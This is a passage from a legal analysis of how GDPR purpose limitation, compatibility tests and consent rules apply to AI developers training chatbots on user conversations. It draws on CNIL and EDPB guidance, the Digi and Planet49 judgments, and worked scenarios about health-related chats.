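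Germany's regulators have focused more on the organisations that use AI. In their 2019 Hambach Declaration, they said that AI must not override purpose limitation, which also applies to using personal data for training. In joint guidance from May 2024, written mainly for organisations that deploy AI, they advised deciding on the field of use and the specific purpose beforehand. A hospital that follows this advice has to define a much narrower purpose for its chatbot than CNIL requires of the company that trained the model.

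The British regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), has a lighter general rule under the UK's version of the GDPR. It says a company has usually done enough if it records its purposes internally and states them in its privacy notice, although no document can make fundamentally unfair processing fair. But in a 2024 consultation on generative AI, the ICO warned that developers who give a purpose as broad as developing a generative AI model would probably struggle to explain which processing it covers.

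### Five wordings, from vague to narrow

Suppose that the company whose chatbot helped the woman in Lyon is drafting the sentence that tells her why it will reuse her conversation. It could choose among these five wordings:

1. "To improve our services." This rules out almost nothing, because the company could describe analytics, model training or a better advertising system as an improvement. It would fail, since it is nearly identical to the Working Party's own example.
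2. "To train AI models." This rules out using her conversation to choose advertisements for her, selling it, or making decisions about her personally. It still covers language models, systems that recognise voices and software that estimates a person's mood. It would fail CNIL's test, which rejects the slightly more informative "development of a generative AI model", and it lacks the detail that the EDPB expects.
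3. "To develop a large language model that can answer questions, write, summarise and translate text, and write computer code." This also rules out image and voice systems. Read strictly, it rules out training an agent to operate a web browser, because nobody would guess that from a list of writing tasks. It would pass CNIL's test, though the EDPB would probably want to know where the company plans to use the model. It does not exclude any kind of conversation.
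4. "To fine-tune the language model in our chat assistant to follow users' instructions when it answers questions and drafts text, using conversations and ratings from the past 12 months." This rules out pretraining, unrelated products and older conversations. It would very likely pass everywhere, because it gives the type of model, its functions and the context of deployment.
5. "To fine-tune model X to refuse medical dosage errors", meaning that the model should decline to confirm or repeat a dangerous dose. This rules out nearly every conversation the company holds. It is easily specific enough. It may fail to be explicit, though, because "model X" means nothing to a user, so the company would have to explain it in plain language.

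Under existing guidance, "training AI models" is too vague on its own, but a company can fix this by adding one sentence. The company still needs a legal basis and, for conversations about medicines, an exception that allows it to process health data.

The letter about her sister's cancer falls within every wording except the fifth, which is about dosage errors. Moving from the second wording to the third makes the purpose specific enough but changes nothing for her. She would notice a difference only with the fourth, which sets a time limit, or the fifth.

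Narrowly worded purposes are hard to reconcile with the rule that a company must specify its purpose by the time it collects the data. A company often discovers from users' conversations that its chatbot confirms dangerous doses, so it could not have listed fixing that problem as a purpose before collecting them. The rule protects users from surprises, but it also pushes developers towards wording broad enough to cover problems they have not found yet.

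The company could rely on the idea of an overall purpose by announcing something like the fourth wording when it collects the conversations, then recording a narrower purpose before each training run. The Working Party expected something similar of its bank, which had to define its purposes more exactly in its internal procedures than in its terms for customers. This works only if the narrower purpose falls within the announced one. Otherwise it is a new purpose, and the company must show that it is compatible with the old one.

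### Does the rule fit a technology with open-ended uses?

Some scholars think no wording can solve the problem. In *Incompatible* (2017), a much-cited article on the GDPR, the legal scholar Tal Zarsky argued that purpose limitation clashes with large-scale data analysis, which can produce uses that neither the company nor the people concerned imagined when the company collected the data. A company that had to name every use in advance would lose much of the value of the analysis.

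Others went further, and Biega and Finck (2021) quote several of them in *Reviving Purpose Limitation and Data Minimisation in Data-Driven Systems* before arguing against them. Lokke Moerel and Corien Prins predicted in 2016 that purpose limitation "will have to be abandoned". Axel Voss and Yann Padova wrote in 2015 that innovation can flourish only if companies may process data without fixing a purpose in advance.

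This argument treats two kinds of uncertainty as one. A developer may not know what people will do with the finished model, but it knows what it will do with the conversations. A dictionary publisher that collects sentences from letters can't foresee how readers will use the dictionary, but it can tell the letter writers that it is compiling one. Zarsky was mostly concerned with data mining, in which an analyst searches existing records for whatever patterns they contain. Training a chatbot on its logs is a planned, repeated process that the developer can describe beforehand.

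The objection is stronger for old logs. A company that stored conversations in 2022 to answer questions could not have told users that it would later train agents to run errands on the web. The law deals with that case through the compatibility test and fresh consent, so the company did not need to predict the new use, but it may be unable to use the old data for it.

CNIL holds that the purpose requirement must adapt to AI without disappearing, and rejects the view that models' unanticipated characteristics make it unworkable. The Working Party had already warned in 2013 that weakening the concept because data processing had changed would be a dangerous mistake.

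Ruschemeier (2025), in *Generative AI and data protection*, sees a deeper conflict between language models and data protection law. The law, she argues, depends on context, meaning who processes which data, in what setting and for what purpose. Language models serve many purposes in many settings, and developers increasingly build them into other products. She cites versions of ChatGPT that advise on laundry stains, suggest recipes or help the user negotiate. When many outside companies can access a model through an interface, she thinks it becomes difficult or impossible to ensure that their uses are compatible with the purposes for which the data was first collected.

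CNIL would answer that developing a model and using it are separate operations, and that whoever uses it must define their own purpose. That answer works as long as the laundry adviser handles only the data of people who ask about laundry. It is less convincing if the model can reproduce details from its training conversations, because those details then reach settings that the original users never knew about.

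Industry groups accept purpose limitation but want regulators to interpret it more loosely. *GDPR & AI*, an industry paper filed in the German parliament's lobby register, argues that people decide how to use general-purpose models after training, so developers cannot foresee the applications. It recommends that regulators recognise "developing and building a general purpose AI model" as a legitimate purpose in itself, if the developer adopts appropriate safeguards. It warns that a narrow interpretation could keep useful applications from emerging in Europe.

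This recommendation is close to what CNIL already allows. CNIL also requires developers to state the type of model and its foreseeable capabilities, which takes a sentence or two. The industry paper explains why developers can't predict applications, but not why they can't name capabilities. The difference matters when plans change. Under the industry's wording, a company could move conversations from training a text model to training a voice model or an agent without changing its stated purpose. CNIL's wording would at least require the company to check whether the new project fits the old description, and that check is most of the protection the rule still gives users.

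### Could a measure make "improvement" specific?

Biega, a computer scientist, and Finck, a law professor, believe purpose limitation can be revived. They studied search engines, recommendation systems and profiling, where companies collect data mainly to improve a service they could provide without it. For example, a search engine can rank web pages by matching words, without storing anyone's past searches.

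They suggest two ways for such a company to make "improvement" more precise. It can say what it will improve, perhaps search results on particular topics. It can also say how it will measure the improvement, for instance by how many places higher a relevant document ranks with the personal data than without it. A regulator could then ask whether the data is needed to produce the improvement.

A chatbot developer could adopt both ideas. For example, it might commit to reducing the share of wrong answers about medicine doses on a fixed set of test questions. This approach suits post-training better than pretraining, because developers already choose post-training prompts for particular skills.

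Biega and Finck acknowledge two difficulties. Developers use many measures of improvement, and these can give conflicting results for the same change. A company must also decide whether it means improvement for all users on average or for the person whose data it takes. In model training it usually means the average, so the woman in Lyon contributes her letter largely for other people's benefit.

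Measures are also stand-ins for what the company wants. Search companies count clicks because they can't observe satisfaction directly. A purpose worded as "raising user ratings" would be precise and measurable, but a company could pursue it and make the chatbot worse, as ChatGPT's overly flattering update of 2025 suggests.

### What a passable purpose leaves open

A third position is that model training is a valid purpose but limits very little. Much of the argument comes from Biega and Finck, even though they defend purpose limitation. In their example, a video service that says it wants to improve user experience fails the test. If its lawyers reworded the purpose as "provide personalized video recommendations", it would very likely pass without changing what it does. They conclude that specification alone places no real limit on how companies can use personal data.

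In a Belgian case from 2021, a school had emailed parents without hiding their addresses. The regulator found a breach because the school did not need to show parents each other's addresses to inform them. Biega and Finck also wonder whether the same email would have been lawful if the school had described its purpose as information and networking between parents. However, the school lost because it had chosen a narrow purpose, which shows that a stated purpose can have consequences.

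The criticism is partly right about AI training. The wording that CNIL accepts keeps the Lyon letter away from advertisers, insurers and developers of voice systems, unless the company can justify a new purpose. But it excludes almost nothing within language model development, because it covers pretraining, fine-tuning and reward modelling for this year's model and later ones.

A broad purpose also loosens the limits on how much data a company may hold and for how long. If the purpose is to stop dosage errors, the company needs only conversations about doses, and it can delete them once the model reliably passes its tests. If the purpose is a model that can discuss anything, any conversation might be useful, and there is no clear point at which to delete it because the company will always have another model to build.

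Regulators could still ask the developer whether it needs so much data. Biega and Finck cite evidence from areas such as personalised search and machine translation that extra data brings diminishing returns. A developer that already has a hundred million conversations might struggle to show that it needs all of the next hundred million. CNIL permits very large training sets, but it expects developers to work out in advance which personal data is useful. A regulator can only judge whether data is useful for a particular purpose, and that is hard to do when the stated purpose is to "develop a language model".

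Careful drafting cannot settle the matter entirely, because regulators must judge necessity against the purpose the company actually pursues, and that is hard to find out. Biega and Finck write that there are virtually no means of checking whether companies' privacy policies match their practice. Users can read the notice, but only the company and, if it investigates, the regulator can see which conversations went into which training run. Investigators would have something to check if the company recorded, for each run, the skill being trained, the conversations used and the date for deleting them. Neither CNIL's compulsory wording nor the EDPB's examples go that far.

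## Can conversations collected to run a service be reused for training?

Developers hold many conversations collected without precise notice that they would be used for training. Some date from before the company mentioned training, some were collected under a vague notice such as "to improve our services", and some belong to a hospital or bank that pays the developer to process them. Unless the people concerned consent or a law authorises the reuse, a company may use such data for a new purpose only if that purpose is compatible with the original one. The Article 29 Working Party (2013) presented this rule as a way to reconcile predictability for individuals with a "pragmatic need for flexibility". For chatbot developers, that flexibility covers repairs and some testing, but probably not training a general-purpose model.

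### When a company needs the test

A company must apply the compatibility test in Article 6(4) only if the new purpose differs from the original ones. CNIL's *Ensuring the lawfulness of the data processing* (2024), a guidance sheet for AI developers, exempts any purpose, even a secondary one, that the company planned and told people about when it collected their data. According to the law firm Fieldfisher, CNIL treats training a system and running it as separate purposes even if the system learns continually from live use, so a developer cannot avoid the test by presenting training as part of running a chatbot.

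The test is unnecessary if the user consents to the new use or if an EU or national law authorises it. According to Thomas Helbing's *CJEU, Judgment of 2 March 2023, C-268/21, Norra Stockholm Bygg*, the Court of Justice considered the legislative exception when a party to a Swedish civil case sought a staff register kept for tax inspections. But no EU law requires chatbot companies to train on their users' chats, so in practice a developer that wants to avoid the test has to ask for consent.

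Under the final text of the GDPR, only consent or legislation can replace the compatibility test, so legitimate interest cannot. An early draft would have let a company skip the test by pointing to one of the ordinary legal grounds. Mondaq, a legal news site, reported that the Working Party feared this would erode purpose limitation and asked the legislators to delete the provision.

A company that collected data with consent has much less freedom to reuse it. The EDPB's *Guidelines 1/2026 on processing of personal data for scientific research purposes* (2026), a consultation draft from April, notes that a change of purpose can contradict the specific terms of the consent. The company must then ask again or find another legal basis. Allowing another legal basis seems generous to the company, because people who agreed to one use can reasonably expect to be asked about the next. The EDPB's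 2021 guidelines on connected cars were stricter and ruled out the compatibility test for data obtained from a user's device with consent. On that approach, if Google obtains consent to use voice recordings to improve its services, it cannot later use them for advertising on the ground that the new purpose is compatible.

A developer also cannot rely on the compatibility test if it collected the conversations unlawfully, for example by storing them without a legal basis. Under recital 50, which explains Article 6(4), a controller must first have met all the requirements for the original processing.

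In the remaining cases, the company has to consider at least these five factors:

- any link between the original purpose and the new one;
- the context in which it collected the data, especially its relationship with the people concerned;
- the nature of the data, especially whether it is special category data;
- the possible consequences for those people;
- the safeguards, such as encryption or pseudonymisation.

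### The forgotten copy in *Digi*

The Court of Justice (CJEU) has not applied this test to model training. The nearest precedent is its 2022 judgment in *Digi Távközlési és Szolgáltató Kft. v Nemzeti Adatvédelmi és Információszabadság Hatóság* (*Digi*), which concerned a Hungarian internet and television provider. In April 2018, after a server fault, Digi copied the personal data of about a third of its private customers into a test database. It corrected the fault but forgot about the copy. In September 2019 an ethical hacker gained access to data on about 322,000 people and alerted Digi, which closed the security hole, deleted the copy and reported the breach. The Hungarian regulator fined Digi 100 million forints (about €248,000) for breaching purpose limitation and for keeping the data too long.

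Digi argued that the copy served the same purpose as the original records, providing the service, so there was no new purpose to test. The European Commission also thought that keeping data secure should not count as a new purpose. Advocate General Pikamäe (2022) rejected this reasoning in *Conclusions de l'avocat général*, the independent opinion that came before the judgment. Pikamäe wrote that lawful collection does not automatically make later uses lawful, and that a regulator has to examine each reuse separately. The facts also weakened Digi's argument, because it had copied only some of the records and admitted at the hearing that the fault had never interrupted the service.

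The CJEU likewise treated testing and error correction as purposes to compare with the original one, but it saw no obvious incompatibility. It required a "specific, logical and sufficiently close link" between the original purpose and the later processing, which must also respect customers' legitimate expectations. It saw such a link because errors in the subscriber database could disrupt the service customers had signed up for. Customers would not be surprised that their provider ran tests to fix a fault. Nothing in the file suggested that the data was sensitive or that the copying itself had harmed anyone. The CJEU left the final decision to the court in Budapest.

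Digi lost on how long it had stored the data. A company may keep a copy made for testing only as long as the tests and corrections require, and the Court of Justice gave no weight to the explanation that Digi had overlooked the copy. According to Halász, in *GDPR principles on purpose and storage limitation in action*, the Budapest court then annulled the finding on purpose limitation, upheld the one on storage and sent the fine back to the regulator, which reduced it to 80 million forints. The Budapest court also suggested that satisfying even one of the five factors may be enough. Relying on that would be risky for developers, because the Court of Justice told national courts to take all five into account.

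*Digi* does give developers an argument, because the Court accepted that a technical use could be compatible even though the company had told none of its customers about the copy. A chatbot that gives wrong answers about medicines is also not working properly, so a developer could describe retraining the current model on those answers as error correction.

This argument weakens the less training has to do with fixing a particular fault. Digi ran its tests to protect a service that the customers in its test database were paying for. The next general-purpose model will serve anyone who buys access, and the developer could have kept answering existing users with the old one. Digi also had no use for its test database once it had corrected the errors, whereas model development has no natural end.

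For that reason, the ruling on storage may constrain developers more than the ruling on compatibility. A company that copies chats to train one model would have to delete the copy afterwards, unless it can name a further purpose that also passes the compatibility test. The Court later held, in its 2024 judgment against Meta, that storing social network users' data indefinitely for targeted advertising is disproportionate, as the National Law Review reported. That ruling may not apply directly to model training, but a developer would find it hard to defend keeping training data indefinitely.

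### One conversation and four uses

Suppose a man in Porto asks a chatbot whether his 81-year-old mother, who takes the blood thinner warfarin, can also take ibuprofen for her knee. The chatbot warns him about bleeding and tells him to ask her doctor. The company's notice at the time gave one purpose, answering users' questions.

Four teams later want the log. Engineers need it to find out why the app crashed while the reply was loading. Testers want to add it to an evaluation set of medical questions. Another group wants to train the next general-purpose model on it. The sales department wants to include it in a collection of health conversations to license to another firm. No court has ruled on these facts, so the table estimates the result of the test for each use.

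| | Fix the crash | Build an evaluation set | Train the next general-purpose model | License a dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Link | Close: the fault interrupted his request | Fairly close, if the company is testing the same chatbot | Loose: the model will do many other things for other people | Almost none |
| Context | He would expect it | He might expect it | He might suspect it, but the company had not told him | He would not expect it |
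| Nature of the data | Health data, though engineers may not need the text | Health data, and the testers want it for that reason | Health data, mixed with everything else | Health data, and the buyer is paying for it |
| Consequences | A few engineers may read it | Staff may read and reuse it for years | A small risk that the model reveals details, which is hard to undo | The company loses control of the log |
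| Safeguards | Restrict access and delete it after the repair | Rewrite the question with invented details | Filter out health chats, remove names, test for leaks, offer an opt-out first | Anonymise it and limit the buyer's uses by contract |
| Likely result | Compatible | Compatible if rewritten and kept for a fixed period | Probably incompatible | Incompatible unless truly anonymous |

Almost any use of a log has some link to the service, because a better product is good for users. If any such link were enough, the link factor would exclude little. *Digi* suggests a stricter test of whether the service the person asked for would be at risk without the reuse. The man in Porto needs the app to stop crashing, and he benefits if the company checks that the chatbot still warns people about warfarin, but his chatbot does not depend on the next model's ability to write code.

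Context is harder to judge. This company told its users only that it would use their conversations to answer questions. A developer could argue that any reasonable user should still expect training, because many people now know that AI companies train on conversations. But that would let an industry habit override what a particular company told its users. The company also holds data about the mother, who has no relationship with it, whereas everyone in the test database in *Digi* was a customer.

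Her prescription is health data in all four columns, so the nature of the data raises the standard for every use. Article 9 also applies separately. The EDPB notes that even researchers whose reuse is presumed compatible still need an exception to use special category data. The son cannot give explicit consent for his mother unless he has legal authority to act for her. A developer cannot know which of its hundred million chats contain someone's prescriptions without running a filter over all of them.

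When assessing the consequences of reuse, it matters a great deal whether the data leaves the company. In *Digi*, Advocate General Pikamäe saw no sign of a negative impact because the same controller kept the data and did not disclose it to anyone else. He also thought that the hacker's later access did not make the copying retroactively incompatible. This suggests that the compatibility assessment covers the risks a company could foresee when it decided on the reuse. Developers still have to consider memorisation, the tendency of models to reproduce parts of their training data, because researchers have known about it for years.

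Safeguards can affect whether reuse is allowed. The Article 29 Working Party accepted in 2013 that they might partly compensate for a change of purpose. In a checklist, CNIL (2026) suggests several that fit AI training, including quick anonymisation or pseudonymisation, measures against memorisation and extraction, and a right for people to object in advance without giving reasons. These measures help the evaluation set most, because a test question about the two drugs and an elderly patient can leave out this man's sentence about his mother's knee.

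The conclusion on general-purpose training is the least certain of the four, and it depends on the chat. If the man had asked for a lasagne recipe, the data would be harmless, and a developer that removed identifiers and gave clear notice could make a respectable case for compatibility. The loose link between the purposes and the lack of warning would still count against it. Fine-tuning the same chatbot to warn more reliably about drug interactions is easier to justify than training the next model, though the developer would still have to deal with the health data.

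Licensing also creates duties for the buyer. Under CNIL's guidance, the seller carries out the compatibility test before it shares the data. The buyer must check that the dataset is not manifestly unlawful, for example because nobody can say where it came from. Anyone who knowingly reuses a manifestly unlawful dataset risks committing the French offence of concealment. A buyer that relies on users' consent must be able to prove that they gave it, and a clause in which the seller promises that it obtained consent is not proof.

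### Does a compatible use need its own legal basis?

On a generous reading of recital 50, a developer that passes the compatibility test needs no further legal basis. This reading is somewhat persuasive, because it is otherwise hard to see why the legislators included the sentence on legal basis.

Regulators now read it more narrowly. CNIL tells developers to always identify a valid legal basis, even for a compatible use. The EDPB warns against confusing compatibility with lawfulness. It says a researcher can often rely on the original legal basis, particularly if that was legitimate interest or a public task, but has to check that this basis also suits the new use. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) describes compatibility and a legal basis as separate requirements that must both be met.

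*Digi* supports the regulators but does not quite settle the matter. In that case, the CJEU said that any processing must respect the principles in Article 5 and satisfy one of the conditions in Article 6. But it was discussing how long Digi could keep its copy, and it did not say whether a new use can rely on the condition that covered the original use. Two other arguments favour the narrow reading. A recital can help interpret an article but cannot override it, and Article 8 of the Charter requires all processing to have consent or another legitimate basis in law.

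For chatbots, the answer affects users' rights. Developers mostly rely on their contract with the user as the legal basis for answering questions, and the right to object in Article 21 does not apply to processing based on a contract. If training could use the same basis, users in the EU would lose the right behind most training opt-outs. If training needs a basis that fits it, the developer has to obtain consent or rely on legitimate interest, which requires a separate balancing test and gives users the right to object. The narrow reading therefore seems better, because a company should not be able to weaken people's rights by changing what it does with their data.

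### The presumption for scientific research

Scientific research is presumed compatible with the original purpose, so a developer would not need to weigh the five factors if it could show that its training was research and if it applied the safeguards that Article 89 requires, such as pseudonymisation.

The EDPB's April draft uses six indicators to identify genuine research. Three of them, a systematic method, verifiable results and a new contribution, resemble CNIL's criteria for privately funded projects. The other three are ethical standards, qualified and independent researchers, and an aim of adding to society's knowledge and wellbeing. Work that meets all six counts as research unless there are reasons to think otherwise. If it falls short on some, the company has to justify calling it research. The EDPB's June factsheet, *Scientific research* (2026), contrasts research with "purely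 an internal data analytics exercise".

Commercial companies' work can qualify as scientific research. Recital 159 of the GDPR calls for a broad interpretation of the term that includes technological development and privately funded research. The EDPB draft includes the example of a start-up that studies bias in generative AI models. The start-up works with a university, obtains outside funding and ethical approval, and publishes a peer-reviewed paper. It may also use the results commercially. An online retailer that analyses its customers to guide its marketing does not qualify, because it shares nothing, has no independent review and pursues only its own commercial interests.

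Training the next chatbot falls between these examples but is closer to the retailer. Developers work methodically, and what they build is often new to science, but they usually publish little about their training data or methods. The EDPB expects researchers to share results, though it accepts that trade secrets may limit disclosure. What developers train also tends to follow the product plan, so it is hard to show that the team was free to choose its own questions. A defined study of how training on real conversations affects bias, with outside review and published findings, could rely on the presumption, unlike a routine training run.

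Under the EDPB draft, a company that collected data for research must apply the full compatibility test before using it for anything else. CNIL adds that if the company later uses the bias study's training set to improve its paid chatbot, it also can no longer rely on the GDPR's other research exemptions. The company may not keep all its logs for future research in general. The EDPB expects it to name at least an area of research and show how it might use the data.

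Statistical processing benefits from the same presumption, but CNIL says that relying on statistical techniques does not qualify machine learning for it. Under CNIL's definition, statistical processing must aim only to produce aggregated figures for their own sake, whereas a developer uses the techniques to build a model. Published counts of what people use a chatbot for fit this definition better, as long as the company doesn't use them to make decisions.

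This is the current law. The Digital Omnibus would add a definition of scientific research to the GDPR, which could change what counts as research.

### New policies and old chats

A company that changes its privacy policy can train on conversations that users start afterwards, if the new wording is precise and the company has a legal basis. The change does not affect the purpose of conversations it already holds, because a company has to fix the purpose by the time it collects the data. Drawing on the Working Party's opinion, the law firm blog WSGR Data Advisor (2013) advised companies not to use general terms and conditions to justify new processing that people had not consented to. X's revised terms of January 2026 allow it to use prompts "for any purpose", but they could not on their own extend the purposes of older prompts.

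Article 13(3) still requires the company to tell people about a new purpose before it starts the further processing. Pikamäe considered this duty especially important where a company relies on a contract, because its customers were never asked to consent. An announcement can count as a safeguard if users have enough time and a simple way to delete old chats or refuse. It does not make the new use compatible, because it cannot change what people expected when they typed their messages.

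Anthropic's 2025 change shows how awkward the dividing line can be, because it excluded dormant chats but covered old ones that users resumed. If a user's choice in the pop-up was valid consent, the company does not need the compatibility test. If it was not, the earlier policy would count heavily against Anthropic under the context factor, because users who have read that a company won't train on their chats have more reason to be surprised than those who have read nothing.

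Anthropic could avoid the problem by training only on messages sent after the change. It knows when users sent each message, so separating them should be easy. But the resulting data would be less useful, because a late reply in a long conversation often makes little sense without the earlier messages.

### Logs that belong to business customers

If a developer trains its own models on a hospital's conversations without the hospital's instructions, Article 28(10) makes it a controller for that use. It then needs its own legal basis and must inform patients it has never dealt with, and regulators can hold it responsible as a controller.

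The hospital may be able to permit the reuse, but a sentence in a standard contract will not be enough. In January 2022 CNIL issued guidance for processors that want to use clients' data to improve their products or develop new ones. Cooley's *France Issues Processor Guidelines* explains that the client must carry out the compatibility test case by case. CNIL thought that improving a cloud service might pass the test with proper safeguards, but it doubted that marketing would.

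The hospital would find it very hard to justify using patients' data to train the developer's general-purpose model. Patients gave their information to receive treatment, doctors owe them confidentiality, and the benefit would go mainly to the developer and its other customers. The hospital could more easily justify instructing the developer to tune a separate model for its own wards. It would then remain the controller, and CNIL would not require a compatibility test if the hospital had told patients about this purpose when it collected their data.

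Smaller customers may struggle to apply the test properly. A dental practice with four employees has to judge what a large AI company will do with its patients' data, but it depends mostly on that company for the facts and has little power to change the contract. Its best protection is not to opt in to training.

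## What would valid consent to training look like?

If the woman in Lyon agrees to let the developer train on her conversations, the developer has a legal basis and doesn't have to show that training is compatible with answering her questions. But her agreement must meet the GDPR's definition of consent in Article 4(11), a "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous" indication of her wishes, made through a statement or a clear affirmative action. Article 7 adds that the developer must be able to prove the consent, keep the request separate from other matters, and make withdrawing as easy as agreeing. According to the EDPB's two-page summary *Consent under GDPR* (2026), consent is valid only if it meets all of these conditions.

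Suppose she opens the app and sees a pop-up headed "Help improve our assistant". It contains one sentence ("We use your chats to improve our services and develop AI models"), a link to the privacy policy, a switch already set to "on", and a large "Accept" button for the company's new terms. Some chatbot companies have used similar designs. The pop-up would fail nearly every condition for valid consent.

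### A switch that starts in the "on" position

The switch is the clearest defect. In September 2013 Planet49, a German online gaming company, ran a prize lottery with two checkboxes on the entry form. Entrants had to tick the first to let sponsors contact them. Planet49 had already ticked the second, which allowed it to place cookies (small files that track browsing) for advertising. A German consumer federation sued. In *Verbraucherzentrale Bundesverband eV v Planet49 GmbH* (2019), the CJEU held that a box users must untick to refuse does not produce valid consent. When someone leaves a ticked box alone, nobody can tell whether she agreed, skipped the text beside it or never noticed the box. The court applied both the 1995 Directive and the GDPR, and found the GDPR's wording even stricter because recital 32 expressly excludes silence, pre-ticked boxes and inactivity.

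Global Compliance News (2020) treats a slider that defaults to "on" as equivalent to a pre-ticked box. A chatbot company could more plausibly argue that its users consent by pressing a button to get past the pop-up, since recital 32 mentions choosing technical settings as a way to consent. But Planet49 also relied on a button, the one for entering its lottery, and the CJEU answered that consent must relate specifically to the data use in question, so a company can't infer it from a click the user made for another reason. Under the EDPB's 2020 guidelines on consent, one click likewise cannot both accept a contract and consent to a use of data.

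An opt-out buried in the settings is even further from consent, since most users never do anything. The ePrivacy Directive, a separate EU law on electronic communications, originally gave users only a right to refuse cookies, but in 2009 the legislature amended it to require their consent. Germany kept applying an opt-out rule to advertising profiles until May 2020, when its Federal Supreme Court followed *Planet49*, as the National Law Review reported.

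None of this makes training opt-outs unlawful, because they rest on legitimate interest instead of consent. However, the EDPB considers it fundamentally unfair to tell people that their data is processed with their consent while relying on another legal basis, and it does not let a company fall back on legitimate interest after the consent it obtained turns out to be invalid. Wording such as Anthropic's "if you choose to allow us to" is therefore risky for any developer whose actual basis is legitimate interest.

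### Can the developer make access depend on agreeing?

The chatbot can draft her letter without training on it, so Article 7(4) counts heavily against a developer that turns away people who say no. The EDPB gives the example of a photo-editing app that works only if users agree to location tracking and targeted advertising, and concludes that their consent is not free. It allows exceptions but expects them to be "highly exceptional". The developer also cannot argue that she could use a rival's chatbot, because her freedom would then depend on what other companies offered.

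Making the service worse for people who refuse causes the same problem. In another of the EDPB's examples, an app asks to read the phone's motion sensor, which it doesn't need, and then works only partly once the user withdraws consent. The company never had valid consent and must delete the data. A fashion retailer that goes back to sending general discounts when a customer withdraws consent to personalised ones does nothing wrong, since it needed the data to personalise them. Google's Keep activity setting is more like the motion sensor example. Google relies on legitimate interest for training on user chats. If it sought consent through the same setting, it would have to explain why someone who refuses training also loses her chat history, when Google could store that history without training on it.

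Whether a company may charge users who refuse consent is less settled. In *Meta Platforms Inc. v Bundeskartellamt*, a 2023 judgment on Facebook, the CJEU held that users must be able to refuse unnecessary processing without giving up the service, and that the company may offer them an equivalent version "if necessary for an appropriate fee". Kuenzler, in *Meta's peculiar acumen*, reads this as allowing even dominant social networks to sell a version without the processing. Dominance doesn't rule out valid consent, but it is an important factor in deciding whether users chose freely, and the company must prove that they did, as SCL, a British society for technology lawyers, notes. In 2024 the EDPB took a stricter line on advertising, concluding that large platforms would usually not obtain valid consent if they offered users only a choice between consenting and paying.

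A chatbot company could try to rely on the judgment by asking free users for consent and selling a plan without training. The two versions would have to be equivalent, so a costly professional plan with a better model wouldn't qualify. Several developers also train by default on their cheaper paid plans, which would undermine their case. It would be simpler and safer to offer the same chatbot at the same price whether or not the user consents.

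Valid consent is also harder to get for work accounts, because the EDPB thinks employees are rarely free to refuse their employer. If a hospital asked its nurses to let the developer train on their chats, their consent would probably not be valid.

### One choice for each purpose

CNIL applied the requirement of specific consent to Google in January 2019. To create a Google account while setting up an Android phone, people had to tick boxes accepting the terms of service and all the processing described in the privacy policy. This covered personalised advertising, speech recognition and every other purpose for which Google relied on consent. People could turn off personalised advertising under "More options", but Google had ticked that setting in advance. CNIL fined the company €50 million. Its announcement, republished by the EDPB as *The CNIL's restricted committee imposes a financial penalty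 of 50 Million euros* (2019), explains that consent is specific only if people give it separately for each purpose.

The pop-up in Lyon has the same fault, since "improve our services and develop AI models" covers at least two purposes. Improving services is also too vague a purpose, since the EDPB applies the rule that "improving user experience" is not specific enough to requests for consent as well.

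The EDPB allows one consent to cover several operations that serve the same purpose, so a developer could ask once about fine-tuning and reward modelling for its chat assistant. It would need to ask separately about using conversations to choose advertisements and about licensing them to another company. A request about training should also briefly mention evaluation sets.

The EDPB has approved a consent request in which a program's installer includes an optional box that users can tick to let it send non-anonymous crash reports to improve the software. "Improve" is acceptable here because the user can see which data the company wants and roughly what an engineer will do with it. A request to use data to "develop AI models" gives the user much less information.

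Separate choices also create work for engineers. Shastri, Wasserman and Chidambaram (2019), in *The Seven Sins of Personal-Data Processing Systems Under GDPR*, point out that each item of data needs its own list of permitted and forbidden uses, which can change over time. For chat logs, developers would have to label every conversation and check the labels before each training run.

Consent can also stop covering what a developer does with the data. The EDPB warns of "function creep", the gradual widening of a purpose after people have agreed to it. In its example, a television network that has consent to use viewing habits to suggest films needs new consent before letting other companies use them for advertising. A developer that has permission to train a text assistant would likewise have to ask again before using the chats to train a voice model or an agent that shops online. Asking for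 consent to train "future AI models" would not solve this, because that purpose is too vague for the consent to count as specific.

Researchers' leeway in describing their purpose extends to consent. Under Recital 33, people can consent to an area of research, and the EDPB suggests asking them again before each new stage. Routine commercial training would rarely qualify for this leeway, but asking for consent in stages would suit it well enough.

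### What the user has to know

For consent to be informed, the EDPB expects the request to cover at least who the controller is, what each purpose is, which types of data the company will use, and the right to withdraw. The request must also name any other controllers that will rely on the same consent. This information must be in plain language and separate from the general terms. In Google's case, CNIL found the information scattered across several documents, some of it five or six clicks away.

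In *Planet49*, the CJEU held that users must be able to work out easily what will follow from their consent, and that for advertising cookies this includes how long the cookies last and whether third parties can read them. Under that standard, a developer seeking consent to training would have to tell users how long it stores their conversations and whether outside reviewers can read them. It would probably also have to disclose that a model can occasionally reproduce its training data, because that is the consequence users are least likely to guess.

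A short screen can't hold everything, so the EDPB accepts layered notices with the essentials first. It also describes a company that tests its consent wording on panels of customers until they understand it, and keeps the results as evidence. Chatbot companies could easily do the same, since they constantly test their interfaces on users.

### Changing her mind

If she agreed with one click, she must be able to withdraw about as easily. The EDPB gives the example of a music festival that collects consent on its ticket website but makes people phone a call centre during office hours to withdraw it, which breaches Article 7(3). For a chatbot, an easy enough method would be a switch in the app that takes effect without a form or an email. Withdrawal doesn't make the earlier processing unlawful, but the company must stop processing the data on the basis of her consent, and must delete it unless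 another purpose with its own legal basis justifies keeping it. The company can easily leave her chats out of the next training run, but removing their influence from a finished model is much harder.

The right to withdraw consent also conflicts with the practice of detaching conversations from accounts. A developer that relies on consent must be able to prove that a user agreed and to find her conversations if she withdraws. It therefore has to keep a protected link between the account and the training copy, at least until it deletes the copy.

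### A request that would probably pass

A better screen might read as follows:

> May we use your chats to train the language model behind this assistant? We would use your messages from today onward, and the replies, to test the model and teach it to follow instructions better. Our staff and contractors may read some of them. In rare cases, a model can repeat something from its training. We delete our training copies after 12 months. You can change your answer at any time under "Privacy", and we will then leave your chats out of later training. The assistant works the same whether or not you agree.

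Two buttons appear under the text, "Yes, use my chats" and "No, don't use them". They are the same size and colour, and neither is preselected. If the company also asks about advertising, it does so on a different screen. It records which version of the text she saw and when she answered.

This is not difficult to build, and it would meet the conditions for valid consent for ordinary data about her, such as her writing style or her questions about Excel. It would leave open whether the developer could train on the letter about her sister.

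### Sensitive conversations and other people's secrets

Her letter contains health data, so the developer also needs an exception under Article 9. For training on private chats, the only realistic one is usually explicit consent. The exception for data that people have manifestly made public doesn't cover a private conversation, and the EDPB notes that Article 9 has no exception for data needed to perform a contract.

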